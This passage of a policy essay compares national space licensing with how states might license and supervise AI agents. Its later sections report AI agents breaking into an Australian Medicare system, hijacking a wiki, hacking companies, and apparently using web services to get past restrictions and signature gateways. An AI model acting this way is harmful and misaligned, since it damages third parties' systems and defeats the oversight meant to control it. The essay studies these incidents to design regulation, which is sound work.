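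The recommendations are not binding, and the resolution states that they do not interpret the space treaties. A state that falls short of them has not necessarily broken Article VI, but they are a reasonable measure of how seriously it takes its duty to supervise private operators.

### From application to end of mission

If a small American company wants to put a satellite that photographs the Earth into low orbit on an American rocket, the mission needs licenses from three agencies. The launch company must get one from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The satellite company needs one from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to use radio frequencies, and another from an office in the Commerce Department to photograph the Earth.

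The launch license involves the most work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025), the launch company must consult the FAA before it applies, and these talks have no time limit. Once the FAA accepts the application, it has 180 days to decide, but it can pause that period while it waits for missing information. It reviews public safety, national security and foreign policy, the payload, the company's insurance, and the environmental impact. It does not check whether the mission is likely to succeed. According to *U.S. Space Dominance* (Inman, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2026), the main safety test allows an expected 0.0001 casualties per operation, or an average of one casualty in 10,000 operations.

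Since March 2026, a single set of rules, Part 450, has covered every launch application. The FAA (2026) says it gives companies more ways to comply. Many of the rules set a required result, such as a maximum level of risk, and let the company propose how to achieve it. This suits a technology that changes quickly, but the FAA must be able to judge unfamiliar methods. An industry advisory group complained in 2023 that the agency did not have enough expertise to do so.

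The FCC reviews a satellite company's plan for avoiding debris, which covers how the company will prevent explosions and collisions and what it will do with the satellite at the end of its life. Once the FCC grants the license, it can enforce the plan. In 2022 it adopted a rule that satellites in low orbit must come down within five years of finishing their mission.

After the launch, the government enters the satellite in a national registry and sends its details to the UN. The Registration Convention calls for these details "as soon as practicable" but sets no deadline. If there are several launching states, they must agree on which one will register the satellite. Cesari, Hobe and Mosteshar explain in *Responsibility in Space Law* that registration gives a country legal authority over the object. It gives the country no power to refuse anything, because the satellite is already in space.

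During the mission, the regulators can ask for information, investigate and impose penalties. The FAA can inspect facilities and fine a company up to $100,000 per violation per day, before adjustment for inflation. It can also suspend or revoke a license if the company has not "complied substantially" with the rules or if public safety requires it. But the FAA supervises only launch and reentry, not a satellite's years in orbit. If the satellite company sells its business, the FCC must approve the transfer of the radio license. The FCC can also revoke that license, but it cannot bring the satellite back, and shutting off the radio could leave nobody able to steer it away from other satellites.

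At the end of the mission, the company should use the satellite's last fuel to bring it down or, if its orbit is very high, move it out of the way. The FCC can't tell until then whether the company has kept its promise to do this, which it may have made 15 or 20 years earlier.

### Activities that no American agency licenses

The three American space licenses each cover a specialized area, so a satellite can get all of them without any agency deciding whether its mission as a whole should be allowed. In 2026 the FCC gave Reflect Orbital a two-year license for Earendil-1, a satellite meant to reflect sunlight towards the Earth. Morgan Lewis' *FAA and FCC Actions Signal Narrower Reviews for Commercial Space Activities* (2026) reports that opponents raised its effects on astronomy, wildlife and aircraft. The FCC replied that its authority covered radio and debris, and that most concerns about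 the reflector were outside it. The FAA normally does not review payloads that the FCC regulates.

This falls short of the General Assembly's first and third recommendations, and arguably of Article VI itself. Congress has known about the problem since at least 2015. That year, according to the law firm Pillsbury, it asked the White House science office to recommend a framework for authorizing and supervising new activities. Several Congresses and administrations then failed to agree on one, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization*.

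In an August 2025 executive order on competition in the commercial space industry, President Trump told the Commerce Department to create a process for authorizing activities that existing rules do not clearly cover, such as manufacturing in orbit or repairing satellites. The department proposed a Space Commerce Certification in March 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Department of Commerce Proposes Space Commerce Certification Process* describes a "light-touch" review by several agencies, with a presumption of approval and a decision generally within 120 days. Companies would still need their FAA, FCC and imaging licenses. The results so far are modest. The department chose four companies for a pilot in November 2026 and has published a draft application form, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Space Commerce Certification*.

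Because the certification is voluntary, it has limited value as a way to carry out Article VI. Companies may find a certificate useful for reassuring investors, but nothing compels a company with something to hide to apply. According to SpacePolicyOnline, the scheme could help companies deal with the government but is probably not a complete solution. Congress would probably have to make authorization compulsory before the scheme could close the gap.

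The same order told the Transportation Department to make existing licenses less burdensome. In July 2026 the FAA proposed that 13 environmental laws, including the Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act, should generally no longer apply to its space licenses. It argues that the reviews duplicate each other and delay launches without making anyone safer. It would keep its requirements on public safety and national security. But the General Assembly recommends that licenses minimize risks to the environment as well as to people and property.

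The FAA faces a growing licensing workload. It authorized 204 operations in fiscal 2025 and expects 507 a year by 2036, according to Amelia Walsh's *FAA Proposes Streamlining Commercial Space Licensing*. In its August 2026 space transportation policy, the White House expects more than 1,000 a year by 2030. The FAA's space office had 158 staff in August 2024, and a new employee can take up to two years to learn to evaluate some applications. If either forecast is roughly right, the office will have to grow, work faster or check less.

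### Britain, France, Luxembourg and New Zealand

Britain comes closer to licensing the whole activity. Its Civil Aviation Authority licenses launches, spaceports and satellite operations from British territory under the Space Industry Act 2018. The Outer Space Act 1986 covers British people and companies operating abroad, including those that only buy a launch. They do not need a British license if the government has arranged with another country to secure compliance. This exemption follows the General Assembly's advice against duplication. A court can issue an injunction to enforce the regulator's instructions if a company ignores them.

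A 2008 French law requires authorization to launch or control a space object. A minister decides after the national space agency, CNES, checks the technical file. French companies also need permission to buy a launch abroad or to transfer control of a satellite in orbit. The operator is liable to victims, but its license caps what it must pay at between €50 million and €70 million, and the state generally guarantees the rest. In Britain, the equivalent cap on what an operator must repay the government has usually been €60 million for a standard satellite mission.

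Luxembourg's 2020 law depends on who actually controls the satellite. Capurso quotes its definition, which refers to authority over the "means of control or telecommand" and the associated monitoring equipment. This is sensible for supervision because inspectors can visit a control room but not a satellite. However, the law covers Luxembourg's people and companies outside the country only where no state has sovereignty, such as on the high seas. A Luxembourg company that ran its satellite from a control room in another country would apparently need that country's permission rather than Luxembourg's, so the law does not fully meet the General Assembly's second recommendation.

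New Zealand created its space licensing system in 2017, mainly because one company, Rocket Lab, wanted to launch from the Mahia Peninsula. It licenses the rocket and requires a separate permit for each payload, so officials look at what the satellite is for as well as how it gets to orbit. New Zealanders also need a permit to launch a payload from another country. Rocket Lab has its headquarters in California, so it also needs an FAA license for launches from New Zealand. New Zealand's government can take a foreign license into account instead of repeating all the checks.

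The laws of Britain, France and New Zealand meet more of the eight recommendations than those of the United States, which has by far the largest industry. All three countries would have required a company that bought a ride on a foreign rocket to get permission. Other countries also give regulators strong powers. South African inspectors can enter a licensee's premises at any reasonable time, and the Russian space agency can shut down an operation that violates its license. Much less information is public about how often officials use these powers.

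The EU Space Act, which the European Commission proposed in June 2025, would set common rules across the EU on debris, collision avoidance and cybersecurity, and would also apply them to foreign companies that sell space services in Europe. Serious violations could bring fines of up to 2% of a company's worldwide turnover, a much larger threat than any fine an American regulator has imposed for a satellite. The United States has objected to the burden on its companies. The European Parliament and the member states must still agree on the act, and under the Commission's timetable it would not apply until 2030.

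### A $2 billion claim under the American launch rules

A license can determine who pays domestically when a satellite or rocket causes damage. Fritz (2026) points out in *Who Is Liable When Things Go Wrong in Outer Space?* that most national systems pass the cost on to the operator and its insurer. The United States instead shares the risk with launch companies in three tiers.

Suppose a licensed American rocket goes off course and hits a foreign port, and the victims win $2 billion from the launch company. The company's insurance is the first tier of payment. The FAA sets the required amount at the largest loss it considers reasonably likely, and the U.S. Code caps it at $500 million for claims by third parties. The requirement is much lower for most launches, and often around $100 million according to *Part 440 Financial Responsibility Aerospace Rulemaking Committee* (2024), an industry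 committee's report for the FAA. If this launch carries $100 million of insurance, the insurer pays that amount and $1.9 billion remains.

In the second tier, the federal government may pay up to $1.5 billion above the insurance, in 1989 dollars. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, estimated this limit at about $2.7 billion in *Commercial Space Launches* (2012), and inflation since then has raised it to roughly $4 billion. The remaining $1.9 billion is well within that limit.

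The money isn't guaranteed, however. Ground Based Space Matters' *U.S. Space Launch and Reentry “Indemnification”* (2018) puts the word in quotation marks because Congress must first provide the funds. After a court ruling indicates that a claim may exceed the insurance, the president has 90 days to send Congress a compensation plan. The part of the U.S. Code's *Paying claims exceeding liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements* that governs these plans limits them to $1.5 billion per accident. Unlike the general ceiling, this limit is not adjusted for inflation. Congress could presumably pass a separate law for the other $400 million. The government also pays nothing for losses caused by the company's willful misconduct.

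Any remainder is the third tier, and it falls on whoever is legally liable, normally the launch company. The $2 billion could divide in several ways:

| What happens | Insurer | US government | Launch company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress funds the full excess | $100 million | $1.9 billion | Nothing |
| Congress funds only a plan at the $1.5 billion limit | $100 million | $1.5 billion | $400 million |
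| Congress funds nothing | $100 million | Nothing | $1.9 billion |
| The FAA had required the maximum insurance, and Congress funds a plan at the limit | $500 million | $1.5 billion | Nothing |

A large company might survive a $400 million bill, but a new one probably would not, and its victims could then lose that part of their compensation. If the port's government claimed compensation directly from the United States under the Liability Convention, the United States would owe it regardless of what Congress had decided about the launch company.

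Nobody knows how well the upper tiers would work. *Commercial Space Launch Indemnification Outdated* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2012) reported that the government had never paid, because no claim had exceeded a company's insurance, and that the average insurance requirement was $99 million. If it is still about $100 million, inflation has cut its real value by more than a quarter. The industry committee nevertheless wants to reduce it. The FAA currently sets insurance so that the chance of a larger loss is about 1 in 10 million, and the committee would accept 1 in 1 million. It argues that much of the industry could not afford a requirement of $300 million to $400 million. That may be true, but the committee's members included companies that buy the insurance, and a lower requirement would leave more of the risk with taxpayers.

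The government's promise is also temporary, although Congress keeps renewing it. It was due to expire in September 2025, but SpaceNews reported that the 2025 defense bill extended it to September 2028. China, France and Russia had no upper limit on their support when the Government Accountability Office compared them in 2012.

All this concerns launches and reentries. The launch company's insurance normally has to last only about 30 days after the rocket releases its payload, while the satellite may stay in orbit for 15 years. British and French licenses can also require insurance for the satellite's time in orbit.

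### What happened when operators broke the rules

Capurso discusses three cases in which a private space mission departed from what its regulators had approved. In the first, the American startup Swarm Technologies wanted to test satellites smaller than a paperback book. The FCC refused permission in December 2017 because it thought they would be too hard to track, which makes collisions harder to avoid. Swarm launched them the next month anyway, on an Indian rocket.

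The FCC knew what Swarm wanted to launch and had already refused permission, but it had no control over the rocket. American companies need an FAA license to launch from the United States or to operate a rocket abroad. Swarm didn't need one because it had only bought space on someone else's rocket. The FCC fined Swarm $900,000 and made it adopt a compliance plan. In 2018 it also warned other satellite operators and launch companies that they must have a license before launch. Swarm could afford the fine as a cost of getting started. Soon afterwards it raised $25 million from investors, which Capurso notes depended on the satellites being in orbit. The FCC later licensed Swarm's commercial network, and SpaceX bought the company in 2021.

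Regulators approved the Israeli lander Beresheet without knowing everything it would carry. Israel authorized the mission, and the FAA reviewed the lander because it would launch from Florida on a SpaceX rocket. One of its sponsors, an American nonprofit called the Arch Mission Foundation, had supplied a digital library to leave on the Moon. After the FAA's approval, the foundation apparently added a few thousand dehydrated tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive in space, without telling anyone. Beresheet crashed on the Moon in April 2019, and the public learned of the tardigrades only when the foundation's founder revealed them that summer.

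No regulator is known to have penalized anyone over the tardigrades. Under the international guidelines on avoiding contamination of other worlds, missions like Beresheet were expected to submit little more than a short plan and some reports, and Capurso finds that the 2024 version left those requirements unchanged. He also thinks it would be unreasonable to blame Israel for failing to discover a secret addition. That seems fair, since an inspector could easily miss a few thousand microscopic animals. But if regulators have to rely on what applicants tell them, they need to punish omissions.

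In the third case, DISH Network, an American satellite television company, had promised the FCC that at the end of the EchoStar-7 satellite's mission it would move the satellite 300 kilometers above the geostationary orbit used by communications satellites. In February 2022, DISH found that too little fuel was left, and the satellite reached only about 122 kilometers above that orbit. DISH admitted the violation in 2023, paid $150,000 and agreed to a compliance plan. Its 2022 revenue was more than $16 billion, so the payment can hardly have mattered, though the bad publicity may have had some effect.

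Capurso describes these as the only known cases, but launch companies have violated their licenses too. In 2024 the FAA proposed fining SpaceX $633,009 for allegedly using an unapproved control room and skipping a required readiness check for one launch in 2023, and using an unapproved fuel facility for another. The FAA knew in detail what the license required and what SpaceX had done instead, but it still took more than a year to propose the fines.

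Capurso concludes that the governments acted with reasonable diligence in all three of his cases and punished the violations when they occurred. This is convincing for Swarm and DISH, which the FCC investigated and penalized, but less so for Beresheet, for which he describes no penalty. Even the Swarm and DISH penalties may satisfy international law but be too small to deter other companies.

### How many operators comply

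Registration works fairly well. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs has reported that states have registered about 88% of the satellites and other spacecraft ever launched. No state has formally accepted the rest as its own. The average also depends heavily on a few countries. SpaceX alone operates more than half of all working satellites, and the United States registers them, so the overall rate can be high even if some governments rarely register anything.

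Compliance with debris rules has improved. According to the European Space Agency's 2025 report on the space environment, about 90% of rocket bodies in low orbit now leave in time to meet the traditional 25-year limit, and about 80% meet a stricter five-year limit. Licensing accounts for only part of the improvement, because some objects are in very low orbits and come down quickly by themselves, and operators have their own reasons for keeping useful orbits clear.

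In the United States, satellites and the rockets that carry them are subject to different rules. The FAA had proposed requiring companies to remove used upper stages within 25 years, but it withdrew the proposal in January 2026, as PolicyRisk's *FAA Pulls Plug on Rocket Trash Rule* reports. A launch company can therefore leave a rocket stage in orbit longer than the FCC would let its customer leave a small satellite there.

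Governments themselves comply selectively when the rules are voluntary. For *Governing Outer Space*, Sandler (2025) interviewed officials from several national space agencies, who said they weighed costs and benefits to decide which parts of the UN's 2019 guidelines on keeping space usable to implement. Sandler argues for regular meetings of the treaty's members to make firmer rules, but the officials' admission is more credible because it goes against their own agencies' interest.

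Evidence on enforcement is thin, and most of it is American. The FCC has required plans for dealing with debris since 2004, but it first fined a company for breaking one in 2023, when it fined DISH. It is more likely that the FCC did not look very hard than that nearly everyone complied for 19 years, since the European Space Agency's reports for those years show many satellites staying in orbit too long, though not all were American. The FAA's staffing suggests that its enforcement is limited too. About 65–70% of its space employees were working on licensing in 2024, which left only about 50 for inspections, enforcement and everything else.

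### Why control is stronger before launch

Regulators are in a strong position before launch because a satellite is useless until it reaches orbit, and the few companies that sell launches need licenses themselves. Officials can inspect the hardware, ask for more analysis and refuse permission without having to prove wrongdoing. The public safety record is good. The FAA licensed 676 launches and reentries between 1989 and 2023, and none killed or seriously injured a member of the uninvolved public. Luck and geography helped, since rockets mostly fly over the sea, but the license also requires operators to choose a safe flight path.

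Insurance also works because the FAA can demand proof of it before launch. It has apparently been enough for every claim so far, but it would cover only a small part of the damage from a major disaster. Victims of an American launch would then depend on Congress or the company's own money for the rest.

Regulators have less leverage after launch, because the company already has its satellite in orbit and they must find violations themselves. They cannot physically reach the satellite, the operator holds most of the information, and fines have been small compared with the value of being in orbit. A company can also avoid its home state's controls on the rocket by buying a launch abroad, as Swarm did, unless the home state requires permission for that too.

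The best remaining sanction is to refuse the next license. This can work on companies that launch often, but a company with no further launches planned has little reason to fear it. When SpaceX's Starship exploded in January 2025 and scattered debris near the Turks and Caicos Islands, the FAA grounded it and ordered an investigation. But the FAA cleared the next flight before the investigation was finished, and that rocket also exploded. The FAA has a legal duty to promote the industry as well as regulate it. SpaceX carries out about five in every six American launches, including flights that take NASA's astronauts and cargo to the International Space Station, so refusing it licenses for long would also disrupt the government's own space program.

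## Whether a state can authorize and supervise AI agents

Space regulators have most of their power before launch, but AI agents have no comparable moment, because a company can start an agent in seconds and give it new tools while it runs. However, a government can supervise a running agent more easily than a satellite, which it cannot reach. It can send inspectors to the AI company, read the agent's records and order the company to disconnect it. A licensing system for agents would therefore have to rely more on supervision than space licensing does.

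### What to license

Capurso gives a figure of almost 300 rocket launches in 2024, or less than one a day. OpenAI's review of its own training and evaluation work covered billions of agent runs. Microsoft reported in 2025 that its customers had created more than a million custom agents in a single quarter, though many of these were probably closer to chatbots. These figures measure different things, since a run may last minutes and a customer's agent may work every day for a year. Even so, there are too many agents for any agency to approve individually, so it would have to license something less numerous.

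One option is for the state to review the model on which agents are built. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that training establishes a model's capabilities and that every system built on the model inherits them. A single review could therefore cover a very large number of agents. But a review before public release misses models that a developer uses only internally, like the one in the Medicare breach. Officials also learn little from it about what each agent will have permission to do. The same model may be harmless when it works on stored web pages and dangerous when it has live internet access and a company's passwords.

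Regulators would also need a way to decide which models to review. EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's threshold for a frontier model is 10²⁶. These thresholds are easy to apply, but they go out of date as developers find ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations.

Licensing the developer would also cover internal research. An airline's operating certificate similarly covers how the airline maintains and flies its aircraft rather than any one flight. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies in 2025, so a regulator could get to know each of them well. Large developers already prepare much of what an application would require. OpenAI's public governance framework, for instance, covers risk assessment, security, incident response and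 advice from outside experts. However, a developer's license would not stop a customer from giving a well-tested model reckless permissions.

A license for the deployer would deal with those permissions directly, but far too many businesses and individuals run agents for officials to examine them all. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief about liability, sorts agents into five levels of autonomy and moves responsibility from the user to the developer as the level rises, much as British law does for self-driving cars. A licensing law could use similar levels and apply only to highly autonomous agents that can reach other people's systems. Enforcement would be difficult, since a user may be able to make an agent more autonomous by changing a setting.

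Governments could also license data centers, which are large, expensive and hard to hide, and require them to check who their customers are. The US Commerce Department proposed identity checks on foreign cloud customers in January 2024. Such checks would help find a company training a large model or running thousands of agents. They would miss an agent running on an office computer. Data center operators also usually cannot see what their customers' programs are doing.

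The last option is to license each high-risk use, such as running medical equipment or part of a power grid. This focuses oversight on uses where an accident could kill people. But the Medicare agent's task, looking up public spending on medicine, would not have been on any list of dangerous uses.

It is probably best to license the large developers, including their internal research, and to require a separate license for the few uses where a mistake could be fatal. Model reviews would then be a condition of the developer's license.

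### Identifiers and logs

An identifier lets the owner of a website find out which company is behind an agent. One method, which OpenAI introduced for its ChatGPT agent in 2025, is a digital signature. The company publishes a key and signs each of the agent's requests, and the website checks the signature against the published key. If the Medicare agent had signed its requests, Services Australia could have used its own records to trace them to OpenAI once it noticed the intrusion. The signatures would not have shown that the agent had gone somewhere it should not.

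The company should add the signature at a gateway that carries all the agent's traffic, because an agent that controlled its own signature could leave it out. The agent might still get around the gateway. *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI's Australia incident* (Hashim, 2026) describes research by the safety organization Transluce that found several more cases of OpenAI agents trying to hack into websites. Transluce suspected that the agents were using web security services to get past restrictions. A website contacted through such a service might see only the service's address.

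A registry would list licensed companies, their models and emergency contacts. China's filing system is a partial precedent. *AI Identity* (2026), which compares the rules on identifying AI in five jurisdictions, reports that the system creates an official record for each public-facing AI service. The paper also finds that governments disagree about what identification is for, and that an agent meeting the EU's transparency rules may violate China's labeling rules. A treaty could avoid much of this disagreement by using its identifiers only to trace an agent to the company that runs it.

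Logs record what an agent did, including its instructions, the addresses it contacted and the files it read or changed. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach about eight weeks after it happened because it had kept its logs. If OpenAI had deleted the logs after 30 days, Australia might never have found out. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, which would be a sensible minimum for research agents too.

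Reading the logs is much harder than keeping them. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to OpenAI, reviewing its agents' activity costs more than $500,000 a day, which few startups could afford. A license could instead require software that screens an agent's actions as they happen and alerts staff to suspicious ones. A regulator could also order targeted searches, such as Anthropic's search of its transcripts for Australian government systems.

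### Incident reports

In 2026 the public often learned about incidents from journalists. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not confirm that its agents had hijacked a German wiki until after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, though OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so. Google discovered in July that its models had hacked other companies in May, but Hashim notes that it did not disclose this until the Wall Street Journal reported it in September.

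OpenAI published its own reporting framework on 16 September and said it "favors disclosure even when significance is uncertain". The company disclosed several other incidents that day but left out the Australian breach, which it had reported to Services Australia six days earlier. OpenAI may have wanted to let the government announce the breach first. Even so, a company that writes its own reporting rules can also decide when to make exceptions.

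OpenAI has also said that AI developers have no clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behavior a developer did not intend. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the company had already signed one, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it, and serious harm within fifteen. These reports go to the EU's AI Office, so the code gave Australia no right to be told about the Medicare breach.

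California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, gives them 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to state emergency officials. An intrusion that injured nobody would probably not qualify. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the Californian and European rules that found three gaps: companies need not report near misses, nobody adds up related incidents that are each too small to report, and a case cannot be escalated on the grounds that the harm would be irreversible. Adding up small incidents is especially important for agents. Transluce found hacking attempts dating from 6 March to 16 September. Six months of failed attempts on websites suggest that a company's controls do not work, even if each attempt is trivial on its own.

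Australian law already requires companies to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, according to The Straits Times. That helps when the company that was broken into knows about it. Services Australia did not know, so an equivalent rule for AI has to apply to the company whose agent broke in. The rule also has to require that company to check its logs for intrusions, because if the deadline runs only from discovery, a company can avoid reporting by not checking.

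Companies will report more if a report does not immediately become evidence against them. Bot Mutiny quotes the Australian government's review, which recommended exploring protections for developers that disclose incidents and near misses. These would be similar to the country's "limited use" rules, which restrict what officials may do with information that companies give them about cyberattacks. The protection should cover only the report itself, so that victims can still sue over the harm. Otherwise a company could escape a claim by reporting quickly.

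### Inspectors and the power to stop an agent

Two developers gave outsiders inside access to their companies in late 2026. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, compares them to the examiners American regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

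OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A foreign victim might need to repair a weakness or preserve evidence before the public report comes out, so a delay could matter a great deal.

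Bank examiners work for a regulator that can demand documents and order a bank to change its practices. METR and the other assessors work at the companies' invitation. They can embarrass a company but cannot compel it to do anything, and neither arrangement obliges them to warn a foreign government. Public bodies often lack the power to compel companies too. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the jurisdictions they studied lacked the power to act on its findings.

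The private arrangements give a rough idea of how many staff a regulator would need. Six resident inspectors at each of twelve developers would be 72 people, less than half the size of the FAA's space office in 2024. Finding them would be difficult because the companies they inspect would want to hire the same people. After Australia announced its regulator, the chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

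Governments can already stop a large developer from releasing a model. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the White House banned Anthropic in June 2026 from releasing its models to people who were not US citizens, and that it later told OpenAI to pause the release of more powerful models. The German broadcaster DW reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request and released it in July.

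Once an agent is running, officials can stop it only by ordering the company to cut off its network access, cancel its passwords and shut down its servers. An intrusion may be over in an hour, so the order would usually come too late for the first victim, but it could still protect the next one. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, a regulator with this power could have made OpenAI take its research agents off the live internet until it had fixed the problem. If Transluce is right that hacking attempts continued into September, such an order would have been justified.

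### What states require now

Four comparative studies from 2026 suggest that few governments regulate agents as such. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer of their own. They read the original laws and policies, with data up to 30 July, and recorded gaps as well as provisions. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. The sample leaves out the United States and China, so it mostly shows what countries in Australia's position have done about models built by companies they "cannot license or tax".

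*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August. Most had suitable institutions, but fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, for limiting what AI systems may do once deployed, or for governing open-source models. Several large Chinese AI companies contributed to the report, but the result agrees with what Schwab and colleagues found by a different method.

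*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) scores how far six sets of rules, including the EU's AI Act, China's rules and American law, cover the parts of an AI system. The average score was 1.9 for the parts that AI systems had before agents and 0.3 for the agent itself, for which four of the six scored zero. None of the sector-specific rules covered one company's agent handing work to another company's agent. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) compares eight jurisdictions as of mid-August. They were chosen for their contrasts, so the comparison cannot show how common each approach is worldwide. South Korea, for example, has a comprehensive AI law, while Britain relies on the regulators of each industry.

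The EU has the most developed binding rules, in its AI Act. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from these developers and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. Separate rules for high-risk systems will apply to some systems from December 2027 and to others from August 2028. The Act exempts most research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is doubtful that it would cover a purely internal model like OpenAI's.

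China requires companies to file public-facing generative AI services with its internet regulator and, since September 2025, to label AI-generated content. The filing rules do not apply to models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the Chinese public. Singapore published a framework specifically for agents in January 2026, but does not penalize companies that ignore it. Singapore asks companies to limit an agent's risks in advance, keep people accountable for it, use technical controls and help users act responsibly.

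The United States has no general license for AI developers. Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that created a framework for federal vetting of powerful models, according to Newsday. DW describes it as a review before public release, which would not cover internal research. NIST, the government's technical standards agency, is working on standards for agents, and *AI Identity* notes that no federal law requires agents to identify themselves. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) contrasts the EU's common rules for 27 countries with an American patchwork of 50 state legislatures and several federal agencies. California's SB 53 partly covers internal research by requiring large developers to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from internal use.

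Australia has no binding rules on agents yet. The standards it plans to legislate in 2027 would require companies to allow independent evaluation of their models, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Its AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations. Bot Mutiny lists six obligations under consideration, which also include publishing a safety framework and keeping up with revised standards. Because these standards would apply throughout development, Australia might become one of the first countries with rules that clearly cover the kind of work that led to the Medicare breach.

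### The Medicare breach under a license

If the United States had licensed OpenAI as a developer in early 2026, the license condition most likely to have prevented the breach would have been a ban on giving a model live internet access while its usual safeguards were off. The agent could still have researched medical spending from stored copies of web pages.

A regulator might not have thought of that condition in time. According to Schwab and colleagues, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body with some of the best specialists in the field, recorded nineteen cases in which agents took unauthorized action against real systems or people during ten of its own evaluation runs. If experts who were testing for dangerous behavior did not prevent it, an ordinary licensing official might well have approved OpenAI's setup. (The institute's agents also show that a state can need supervision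 itself.)

Continuous monitoring is the condition that would have detected the breach. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have flagged the activity, but iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites sources who say that in July OpenAI took a week to notice another intrusion by its agents. A license should therefore require the company to test its monitoring, for example by having staff stage an intrusion and timing how long it takes to detect.

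A reporting deadline would have shortened the delay by less than one might expect. About eight of the twelve weeks passed before OpenAI's security team recorded the breach on 12 August, and only about four between then and the email. The following dates assume that OpenAI would have reported on the last permitted day:

| Rule | Australia hears by |
|---|---|
| No rule (what happened) | 10 September |
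| 15 days from discovery | 27 August |
| 5 days from discovery | 17 August |
| 72 hours from discovery | 15 August |
| Monitoring that detects the breach within a day, then 72 hours | About 23 June |

Shortening the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would have saved 12 days, and good monitoring would have saved more than seven weeks on top of that. The monitoring condition matters more than the deadline, though diplomats are likely to argue about the deadline because it is a simple number.

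The report must also reach someone who can act on it. Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September, and another OpenAI executive met senior officials on 14 September. According to Hashim, neither appears to have mentioned the breach. OpenAI and the government held their first technical discussion on 22 September, twelve days after the email. A license could require the company to contact a named official in the affected country and to have an engineer available within a day.

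### Objections to licensing

A state's approval of an agent may soon be out of date, because the company can replace the underlying model, retrain it or connect it to new tools. An agent with a memory may also behave differently after months of work. Licensing the developer partly avoids this problem, because a condition such as "no live internet access without monitoring" applies to whatever model the company is using. The company would also have to report major changes. But a more capable model may defeat safeguards that worked on its predecessor, so the regulator would need to test them again whenever capabilities rise sharply, and would sometimes do so too late.

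Review could also slow useful work. The FAA has 180 days to decide on a launch license, and an AI company may release several models in that time. Delays also harm security, since a model that can find weaknesses in software can help defenders repair them. Licensing the developer would avoid most of the delay because the developer would not need permission for each experiment. For new models, the law could let the company proceed after a short deadline unless the regulator objects. Experiments that cannot reach outside systems should not need review.

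State access to logs threatens privacy. An agent that manages someone's email leaves a record of it, so a government with access to every log could read a great deal of private correspondence. Research runs like the one in the Medicare breach pose less of a threat to privacy because they have no customer. When agents do serve customers, the company should keep the logs. Inspectors could check which systems an agent had contacted and what it had changed, but should need a court order to read a customer's documents. The EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending Europeans' data to the United States because of American surveillance. Even with these limits, a license that let American officials examine an agent's work for a German company could lead to a third case.

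### Small deployers and open-weight models

Most small businesses that use agents rent the model from a large developer or a cloud company. A bakery whose agent orders flour does not need a license, because the developer can do most of the supervision through the bakery's account. The developer's license could require it to verify customers who want powerful permissions, keep logs, and suspend agents that attack other systems. Banks must similarly check their customers and report suspicious payments. A regulator would then supervise a few dozen companies, which together could monitor millions of agents.

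Open-weight models take the developer out of this arrangement because their users need no account, can remove the safeguards and can run agents without logs. The regulator's last chance to control such a model is before publication, when it can require the publisher to test for dangerous abilities. But a license condition has little effect on a foreign publisher, and many of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies.

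States keep some control over the use of open-weight models. A state can inspect a hospital or bank that runs one as easily as any other, and anyone who wants to run thousands of agents will probably have to rent computers from a company that can check who they are. Open-weight models have also tended to trail the best closed ones by some months, so if inspectors find a dangerous ability in a licensed developer's model, governments and website owners have a little time to prepare before the same ability becomes freely available.

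None of this would stop a capable person with a few machines, and no state could honestly promise to supervise that person continuously. A treaty could therefore make states directly responsible for the developers they license and require only due diligence for everyone else. That difference would give governments a reason to license fewer companies, so the treaty itself would have to define which developers need a license.

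## Which state is responsible, and the problem of flags of convenience

A state can enforce a license only against a company it has power over, and a single AI agent can involve companies and users in several countries. Suppose a developer in country A builds a model, and a company incorporated in country B uses it to run agents on rented servers in country C. A customer in country D asks one of the agents to find cheaper shipping. The agent breaks into a port's booking system in country E and deletes thousands of bookings.

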